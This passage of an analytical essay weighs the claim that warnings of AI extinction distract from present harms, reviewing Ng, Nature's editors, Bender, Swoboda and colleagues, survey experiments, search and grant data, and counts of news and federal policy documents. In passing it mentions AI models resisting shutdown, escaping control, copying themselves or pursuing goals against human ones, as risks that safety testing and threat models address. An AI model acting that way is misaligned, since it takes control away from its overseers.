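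*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president), argues that making extinction a global priority would divert resources from the effects of AI on workers, cybersecurity, privacy, biased decisions and misuse by authoritarian governments. Whether that happens depends on who is paying. A donor who cares only about extinction would not otherwise have funded an audit of hiring software, so that donor's grant takes nothing from work on present harms. But a public agency with a fixed budget for AI research has to take the money from another AI project.

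Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wanted governments to focus the meeting on the danger that generative AI posed to coming elections, DailyAI reported. If you worry so much about something "out there", he said, "you spend less time worrying about stuff right here in front of you". His better-known remark, that fear of AI resembled old moral panics about video games and bicycles, is about whether the fears are justified rather than what they displace (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

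AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* similarly argues that the summit's focus on frontier risks affected "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had defended that focus by saying that nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on the frontier. If she was right, the summit filled a gap, but the ministers who attended still had limited time for AI.

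On 17 September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the fear of extinction was "much more science fiction than science", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, had just resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of both were calling for the industry to pace its development of frontier models. Ng agreed that AI carries risks, including in cybersecurity, and wanted the industry to work on "practical engineering problems". Asianet Newsable adds that he wanted better testing and safeguards. In its paraphrase, he argued that extinction fears could "distract from practical AI safety work", which is a fair reading of the contrast he drew.

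Neither outlet reports an example from Ng of a test or safeguard that engineers had neglected. Safety teams have limited staff, so checking whether a model resists being shut down can take time away from checking whether it leaks customer data. But the work is hard to divide between catastrophic and practical risks. Testing whether a model can break into computers addresses both Ng's concern about cybersecurity and other people's fear that a model could escape control.

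### The same complaint, with opposite policies

Many AI ethics researchers also make the distraction argument, though they want much more regulation than Ng or Clegg do. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial supporting them, which the AI Now Institute excerpts in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Nature*'s editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They said doomsday talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The economics blog Marginal Revolution objected in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editors had dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement". That objection is fair, but the editors' two complaints about the debate could still be right.

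Bender, who had objected to the pause letter's use of her work, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They list harms from AI products already on the market, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that managers use to underpay workers. As an example of how distraction might work, they cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in the summer of 2023 to curtail the "most significant" risks. They call the commitments toothless and criticize them for hinting at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasizing real ones.

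Timnit Gebru, a co-author of Bender's 2021 paper, saw the existential-risk narrative as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the "sci-fi narrative distracts us from those tractable areas" where work could start immediately. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) includes her remark and several others from the same month. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, also thought frightening stories were drawing attention away from the problems regulation should solve.

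The two groups disagree about how the warnings affect regulation. Ng thinks they encourage it, and Hogg reported that he said in 2023 that no regulation would be better than what governments were proposing. *Nature*'s editors thought the warnings made regulation less likely. Both could be right if fear of extinction leads to strict rules for the largest models while delaying rules for hiring software or facial recognition. Even if legislators agreed that existential risk was a distraction and dropped it from the agenda, the groups would disagree about what to do instead. Bender would want the time spent on binding rules for AI products, while Clegg would warn that governments tend to overreact to new technologies.

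Gomez's position was somewhere in between. He saw "real room for regulation", and his examples of present harms would have fit in *Nature*.

### What would the critics do instead?

| Critic | Concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gomez | Automated accounts that fake a public consensus, and bad medical advice | Proof that social media users are human, and a doctor's oversight of medical chatbots |
| Ng | Cybersecurity and other practical engineering problems | Better testing and safeguards |
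| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Safe development without a coordinated slowdown | Competition and legal liability |
| Joanna Bryson, professor of AI and ethics | Unsafe products | Regulation, audits and documented good practice |
| Alex Engler, policy researcher | Company claims that nobody can check | Independent access to large models, and audits of them |
| *Nature*'s editors | A debate that leaves people out | Seats for researchers who study harms and for the communities at risk |
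| Hanna and Bender | Discrimination, surveillance and mistreatment of workers | Policy based on solid research into those harms |

VentureBeat reported Bryson's and Engler's views in its coverage of the pause letter, and Asianet Newsable reported Zuckerberg's in September 2026. Most of the remedies apply to a product or its use, as LeCun's did when he compared AI with cars and drugs. This is practical because a medical regulator already knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like, and a court can identify the person an algorithm wronged, without forecasting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

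The main reply is that product rules that apply at the point of sale would come too late for risks that arise earlier. A company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. During that time, thieves could copy the model's parameters, or the model could attack other computers while engineers are still testing what it can do.

Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. An accident costing $10 billion and one costing $1 trillion would both bankrupt a company worth $10 billion, so the threat of damages gives its owners no extra reason to prevent the larger one. In the worst case, human extinction, there would be no court left to award damages. Liability therefore suits harms such as fraud and biased decisions much better than catastrophes.

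Testing can start before release. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one" and said companies could move quickly and pause when a system is not safe. His approach would cover risks before release only if each company tests early and is willing to pause while its rivals continue, which is the problem Pichai raised in 2023. Engler's proposal is more promising here because it relies on outside auditors instead of the company's own judgement, and they could examine a model during training as well as after its release.

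The European Union's AI Act already puts both kinds of risk into one law. One of its recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose, lists cyberattacks, disinformation, major accidents in critical sectors, and lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons. It also mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Her conclusion that Europe settled the argument in law before it broke out is too strong, because a recital imposes no duties and a list does not show how much time officials will give each item. The recital does show that legislators could include one kind of risk without leaving out the other.

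### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, broke the distraction argument into explicit premises to test it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has an interest in the argument failing. The paper lists his affiliation, and readers can check its reasoning.

Their version starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

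- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

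| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it displace other work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has risen sharply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, as money could support both |
| Dominant executives | They are prominent but not alone | Their existing power is a likelier cause | Lobbying for self-regulation could |
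| Debate framed around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Some, if they also play down current harms |
| Legislation about the future | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

Their claim about investment is well supported. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. But *Nature*'s editors were also worried about competition between countries, including over military AI, and figures for generative AI funding provide little evidence about that competition.

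Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Statement on AI Risk as well as executives, but the signatures do not show whom ministers consulted afterwards. The researchers' better point is that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks, so rich companies evidently do not need to warn of extinction to be heard.

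Their evidence about how companies frame the debate is thinner. They cite Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate images from Google's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. But an executive has to talk about a present harm when his own product is in the news for causing it, so his response does not show what companies prefer to discuss the rest of the time. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If that is true, OpenAI privately discouraged some warnings, but it could still have talked publicly about distant risks.

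For legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These examples show that existential risk did not take over the agenda, but it may still have taken time from other issues, because legislators and their staff have to work on a bill whether or not the governor signs it.

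Swoboda and colleagues also reject the premise that these effects would amount to distraction. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum and cite Grunewald's evidence that existential risk may even draw attention to other AI risks. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data makes sense as a way to reduce present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to reduce that risk. Overall, they find the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

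That verdict is reasonable for the argument Swoboda and colleagues tested, but critics could make a stronger one. The tested argument needs all four effects, while a critic who showed that legislators had neglected present harms would need only that one. The paper hardly addresses Ng's version, because none of the effects concerns how ordinary people rank harms or what safety engineers work on. The verdict also depends on the critics having the burden of proof, since the paper shows only that they have not demonstrated displacement, and it may still have occurred.

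### Is attention finite?

Richards and colleagues, by contrast, argue that attention is zero-sum, so any issue that rises up the agenda must push another down. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what to notice, so public debate tends to gather around a few subjects at a time.

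Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and then decides to give 20 hours to existential risk. If its total stays at 100, the time spent on present harms falls to 80 hours. But if warnings of catastrophe persuade parliament to raise the total to 130, it rises to 110. The committee's work on present harms shrinks only if the total grows by less than the time given to existential risk.

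The additional hours still have to be taken from other issues. Richards and colleagues expect climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration to lose attention as well. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Statement on AI Risk, similarly objects that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. When it came out, the world was still in a pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. So attention can be finite overall and still be drawn from other global risks rather than from present AI harms.

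Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". A fixed supply of attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. The asymmetry depends on two further assumptions, that work on present harms also reduces the long-term danger, for example when researchers learn to detect manipulation by AI, and that rules designed to prevent extinction fit present harms badly.

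They give examples of measures against existential risk that could hinder work on other AI risks. Restricting the release of open-weight models might help prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A questionnaire asking researchers how their work adds to existential risk could take time from checking whether results are reproducible or whether models reinforce social biases. But they accept that some rules help with both kinds of risk, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Whether work on existential risk helps or hinders work on other risks therefore depends on the measure.

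### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Even if attention is finite, people still have to decide how much of it an unlikely disaster deserves. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing the risk of extinction from AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outranks every ordinary problem. They think nobody really sets priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, for example, yet societies spend relatively little on preventing an impact.

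The philosopher Huw Price defends a more modest rule in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial. Under this rule, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price has ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which he and a co-author disclosed in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the reply. His rule also applies to finite losses, and people already follow it in ordinary life. For example, hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real heart attack is much worse.

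Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers' warnings about seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The managers were confident but wrong by a factor of about a thousand, even though people had far more experience with spaceflight than anyone has with superintelligent AI.

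Price suggests the safety of commercial flights, which have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough standard for AI. According to Constantin, Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly 1 in 10 million over a century. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since Price's is per flight and Ng's is per century, but Ng could apparently accept Price's standard and still think the danger small enough to ignore.

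It is hard to be sure enough of such a small number. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ng is badly mistaken and that, if he is, the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, about a thousand times his estimate. To rely on his figure, we would need to be almost certain that his reasoning contains no serious error, and other leading researchers think it does. This disagreement is enough to justify looking into their scenarios, though it doesn't show that those scenarios are plausible.

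The possibility of catastrophe does not justify every proposal to prevent it. Price considers the objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently horrifying story could stop almost any activity. He replies that society has to rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply is a reason not to ignore the risk, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget between AI extinction and the next pandemic.

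Richards and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They support some research on existential risk and object only to ranking the risk alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. The *Nature* editors' instruction to "stop talking" about AI doomsday is much harder to defend, because researchers cannot find out whether a danger is real without discussing it.

### When the two concerns help each other

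Price thinks AI policy should deal with short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions made now can limit later options. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks—But That Doesn’t Mean We Shouldn’t Talk About Present Harms Too*, argue that work on present harms can also help prevent extinction. Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, has said that people worried about existential risk should support those who warn about immediate harms, according to GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer*.

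There are good practical reasons for such an alliance. An agency that audits hiring software needs technical staff, access to companies' models and the power to make companies fix what it finds. It would need the same things to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and after several years of practice on ordinary cases it would do this harder job better than a new agency. This argument should appeal to both sides, but it works only if governments give the agency enough staff for both jobs.

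More staff would not settle every conflict, though. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for bias, and small companies can build on it without depending on a large laboratory, but people who want to remove its safeguards can get it too. A government still has to decide whether to allow its release.

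## What does the evidence say about distraction?

The easiest part of the distraction argument to test is whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, because researchers can show the warnings to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants and found no consistent fall in concern about those harms. The evidence on money, legislation and official agendas is much weaker, because most of it records what funders, journalists and lawmakers did, but not what they would have done without the warnings.

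### Three experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

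Participants then rated several things AI might do, on questions that varied by study. In Study 1, in February 2024, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later realised that this "capability" question could mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood (the chance of an outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

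The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would probably look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The researchers therefore report both an ordinary and an adjusted P value. The ordinary P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment raises it to account for the number of tests.

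The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
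| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

In both studies that used the five-point scale, the headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point.

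If warnings of extinction had also distracted people, the ratings of immediate risks should have fallen, but six of the seven estimates rose. Only one of those increases remains statistically significant after the adjustment, so the results are weak evidence that the warnings make people more worried about present harms. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of concern.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. This fall disappeared when Study 3 repeated the question with more people. The published P value for Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so its data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.18 to a rise of about 0.40, but not with a fall of 0.42. That is a better reason to dismiss the Study 2 result than its adjusted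 P value of 0.051, which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05 but is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049 would have been.

Study 3 also had each respondent rate every statement about immediate risks, while Study 2 gave each respondent one at random, so the later result depends less on which statement people saw. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so if the fall in Study 2 came mainly from its British half, nobody has yet tested whether it replicates. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error that includes zero, so any real effect is probably small.

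Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones. Even after reading the apocalyptic headlines, they were still much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about existential risks, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. So the fear that extinction has pushed bias and unemployment out of people's minds does not fit this sample.

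Oddly, respondents rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and of benefits. If they were rating the size of the harm, a catastrophe for humanity should score higher than a biased hiring decision. They may have been rating something looser, such as how much an issue matters to them, which would make the impact scale an imprecise way to detect distraction.

### What five headlines cannot show

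The experiments measured the effect of a single short exposure. Critics of existential-risk advocacy worry mostly about years of repetition, in which each news story, speech and summit shifts the debate a little. The effect of five headlines could be too small to detect and still add up over time, or it could fade within a day.

By February 2024 the pause letter was almost a year old, and many participants in every group, including the control group, had probably already heard that AI might destroy humanity. The experiments therefore compare people who had just read five more warnings with people who had not. If the 2023 debate had already reduced concern about present harms, it would have done so in all the groups, and the comparison would not detect it.

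Participants could also give ten out of ten to both misinformation and extinction, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. Rankings test priorities more closely because one item can move up only if another moves down. Studies 1 and 2 included rankings, but the article bases its case against the distraction claim on the ratings. Study 1 also asked how important other societal issues were. That question is relevant to Richards and colleagues' fear that climate change and pandemics would lose attention, but the article concentrates on AI's own risks.

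In the text of their article, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, which does not prove that there is none. The article's title goes further, stating that the narratives "do not distract". The data support roughly what Hoes said in the University of Zurich release, that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

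The participants were members of the public on an online research platform, not legislators, foundation officers or safety engineers. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the risks of treating AI as human. They take the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but think the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention is still an open question.

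### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

Erich Grunewald looked for effects on institutions in late 2023, when most people on both sides were simply asserting that distraction did or did not occur. He works in AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to the existential-risk camp than to its critics. He considered five kinds of evidence: new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, foundation grants and the history of environmentalism. He thought each was weak alone, but together they gave some reason to believe that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced attention to present harms.

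His main policy evidence was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed many present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills between June and November on liability for AI content, privacy technology, workers' rights, content disclosure, electoral interference, deepfakes and transparency. This shows that present harms stayed on the agenda in Washington. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and critics could reply that there would have been more or better bills without the talk of extinction.

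Grunewald analysed the search data more formally, using Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in some other topic, such as copyright, and that interest in existential risk may also directly affect interest in the other topic. He then controlled for general interest in AI to estimate that direct effect. The method works only if nothing else drives both kinds of search.

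He expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move searches for a topic from their median to about the 62nd percentile.

| Topic | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in existential-risk searches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
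| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

Grunewald tested 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, including algorithmic bias, the interval includes zero. Two of the other four effects are positive and two are negative. Copyright was the only present harm that he said may have lost attention, but the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. That effect is small, though AI ethics is the topic critics would most want to protect.

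Searches for copyright still rose by 1.3 standard deviations after existential risk became prominent, and searches for AI ethics rose by 1.0. A negative effect in the model therefore means that searches rose less than expected from the growth of interest in AI. Copyright is also a poor measure because most searches for it have nothing to do with AI.

Grunewald accepted that the model was "not accurate", since other events probably affect both kinds of search. If a major copyright lawsuit made the news in a week when nobody was talking about extinction, searches for copyright would rise while searches for existential risk stayed low, which could look like displacement in the model. His own check is not very reassuring either, because the estimated effect on searches for Bender, a critic of extinction warnings, is four times the effect on searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was issuing them.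 Bender may have gained because journalists wanted a critic to quote, but the difference may also be noise.

Twitter followers are a simpler measure. AI ethics advocates gained them at least as fast during and after spring 2023 as before. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a critical reply to the pause letter, gained many around the time existential risk became prominent. But following an account is free, so follower counts are weak evidence of who was getting money or access to ministers.

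The grants are more useful evidence because a foundation has to choose what to fund. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on present harms, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That raised its support from about $110,000 to $440,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

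Grunewald thought these grants made only the worst and most immediate outcomes implausible. Grants can take months to arrange, so funders may have decided on some of them before the warnings. The two foundations in his table were already committed to AI ethics and would probably be among the last to stop funding it. A stronger test would track total spending on both kinds of work for several years, including money from new donors, and look for groups that lost support.

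Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism adds almost nothing, as he more or less admitted. People sometimes argue that worrying about extinction need not distract from AI bias, because worrying about climate change has not distracted from local pollution. Grunewald was unsure that climate change had caused no such distraction, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and arguably deserves more attention than it gets.

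Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's findings, so readers should not count the two as independent confirmations.

### Who sets the agenda?

Some critics say that institutions are distracted, whatever the public thinks. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, describe a "visibility gap" in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that researchers have documented a wide range of real harms, while prominent governance initiatives, such as Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, have concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes.

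One review of 167 papers on the risks of large AI models sorted the risks into 14 categories. Many papers were about bias and discrimination, about 20% raised misinformation or malicious use, and about 10% dealt with environmental harm. Extreme scenarios received less attention. The review is decent evidence about the academic literature up to 2023.

However, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues measured only one side of the gap. They did not code the summit's documents or the G7's in the same way, so their claim about governance is supported by examples rather than measurement. Even a measured gap would not show distraction. Officials might concentrate on catastrophic risks because academics were neglecting them, which was roughly how Michelle Donelan defended the summit.

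The summit's agenda is still the best single piece of evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, although he gave it less weight than the American executive order.

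He thought an international meeting would naturally choose global dangers, just as an environmental summit might discuss climate change and leave litter to local councils. The organisers similarly wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, which they considered "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by individual countries.

That explanation is only partly convincing, since misinformation crosses borders easily and an employer in one country can buy biased hiring software from another. But the summit was a new event, so there is no earlier agenda to compare. Its agenda shows what one government chose to emphasise for two days. To show that the summit displaced work on present harms, critics would need evidence that ministers would otherwise have met to discuss those harms, or that they later put less effort into the processes the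 organisers mentioned.

### What newspapers and lawmakers wrote about

Existential risk does not seem to have dominated news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and lost privacy, in 32.9%. An article could fall into several categories.

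Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and it reached 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East. A follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that coverage of most kinds of AI risk, though not privacy and security, differed significantly between countries. British and American critics could therefore disagree about "the media" even if each described their own country's newspapers accurately.

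These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the articles' claims, then checked 1,060 of its decisions by hand and found about 15% plainly wrong. Paywalls and dead links kept them from collecting most of the articles they had found. A count also gives a front-page interview about extinction the same weight as a short item about a chatbot. But if the press had written mainly about extinction, errors of this size would be unlikely to hide that.

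The bigger problem is that the figures combine almost three years of coverage. Existential risk's share of articles could have risen from almost nothing to a tenth in mid-2023 while discrimination's share fell by the same amount, and the totals would not show it. Even a fall in discrimination's share would not prove distraction, because the total number of articles about AI may have grown.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide similar counts for American policy in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills, enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether each document mentioned any of 24 risks and whether it set out detailed measures against them.

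| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
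| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Loss of control, the scenario critics most often call science fiction, ranks near the bottom. Fraud appears in about four times as many documents and privacy in nearly five times as many. These figures give little support to the claim that fear of rogue AI took over federal policy.

Counting catastrophic misuse as existential risk changes the result, because dangerous capabilities and mass harm each appear in more documents than discrimination does. But some of those documents deal with ordinary cybercrime, which Ng would call a practical problem, so counting them all as talk of extinction would be misleading.

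Critics who care about workers and the environment are right that federal documents rarely address those subjects. But the documents address AI pursuing its own goals about as rarely, so attention to that risk does not obviously explain the neglect. Hung and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that questions of distribution are hard to agree on. In the wider archive from which the documents come, environmental harm, concentration of power and the devaluation of human work are also among the least-covered risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that over 1,000 documents from that archive have been mapped.

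Like the news figures, these counts cannot show change because they combine documents from before and after the warnings of 2023. They also give a bill that failed without being read the same weight as an executive order, and they leave out state laws, as well as general laws on discrimination or fraud that apply to AI without mentioning it. A researcher could use the documents' dates to compare the years before and after May 2023, but that would not measure how much time legislators and their staff spent on each subject.

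### Which claims has anyone tested?

| Version of the argument | Evidence that bears on it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The public worries less about present harms | The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi | No consistent short-term effect; repeated exposure remains open |
| News coverage neglects present harms | Article counts by Allaham and colleagues | Present harms dominate; no evidence on change over time |
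| Funders abandon present harms | Grunewald's list of grants | No sudden collapse by late 2023; too few funders to say more |
| Legislators neglect present harms | Grunewald's policy review and the counts by Hung and colleagues | Present harms remain on the agenda; the cost in time is unknown |
| International meetings neglect present harms | The 2023 summit's roundtables | One agenda that favours the critics, with no comparison |
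| Talented people choose other work | None of these studies | Untested here |
| Government AI institutes neglect present harms | None of these studies | Untested here |
| Engineers neglect practical safety work | None of these studies | Untested here |

Only the claim about public opinion has been tested in a real experiment, and the results went against it. Gomez's complaint about the public's "mind space" therefore has little support, at least as a claim about what people worry about. The strongest claims about funders and legislators, that present harms drop off their agendas, also look wrong, but all of these studies could have missed a modest loss of money or time.

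Ng's September 2026 version of the distraction argument is about the work safety engineers do, which can't be measured with surveys or newspaper counts. The laboratories could test it, because they know how many staff and how much computing power they assign to each kind of safety work. Figures for several years would show whether practical work shrank as concern about extinction grew, or whether both grew.

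## Are the catastrophic scenarios science fiction?

Ng called extinction fears science fiction in September 2026, repeating a judgment he had held for more than a decade. LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have also dismissed the danger, for different reasons. Ng thinks it is too remote to work on, LeCun expects engineers to build future systems that people can control, and Andreessen denies that a machine can have goals at all.

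Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to catastrophe. In one, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people cannot stop it. In the other, people misuse AI or have an accident with it. These objections apply only to the first route, because a program with no goals of its own could still help somebody make a weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed that an AI system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents. Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. But killing everyone with a chemical or even a biological weapon would be very hard, so the argument about extinction is mostly about loss of control.

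### The critics' technical case

At a conference in 2015, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison does not rule out the problem arising one day. Eight years later, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he wrote that humanity was unlikely to lose control of AI, a judgment he has not withdrawn, but he gave no technical reason for it.

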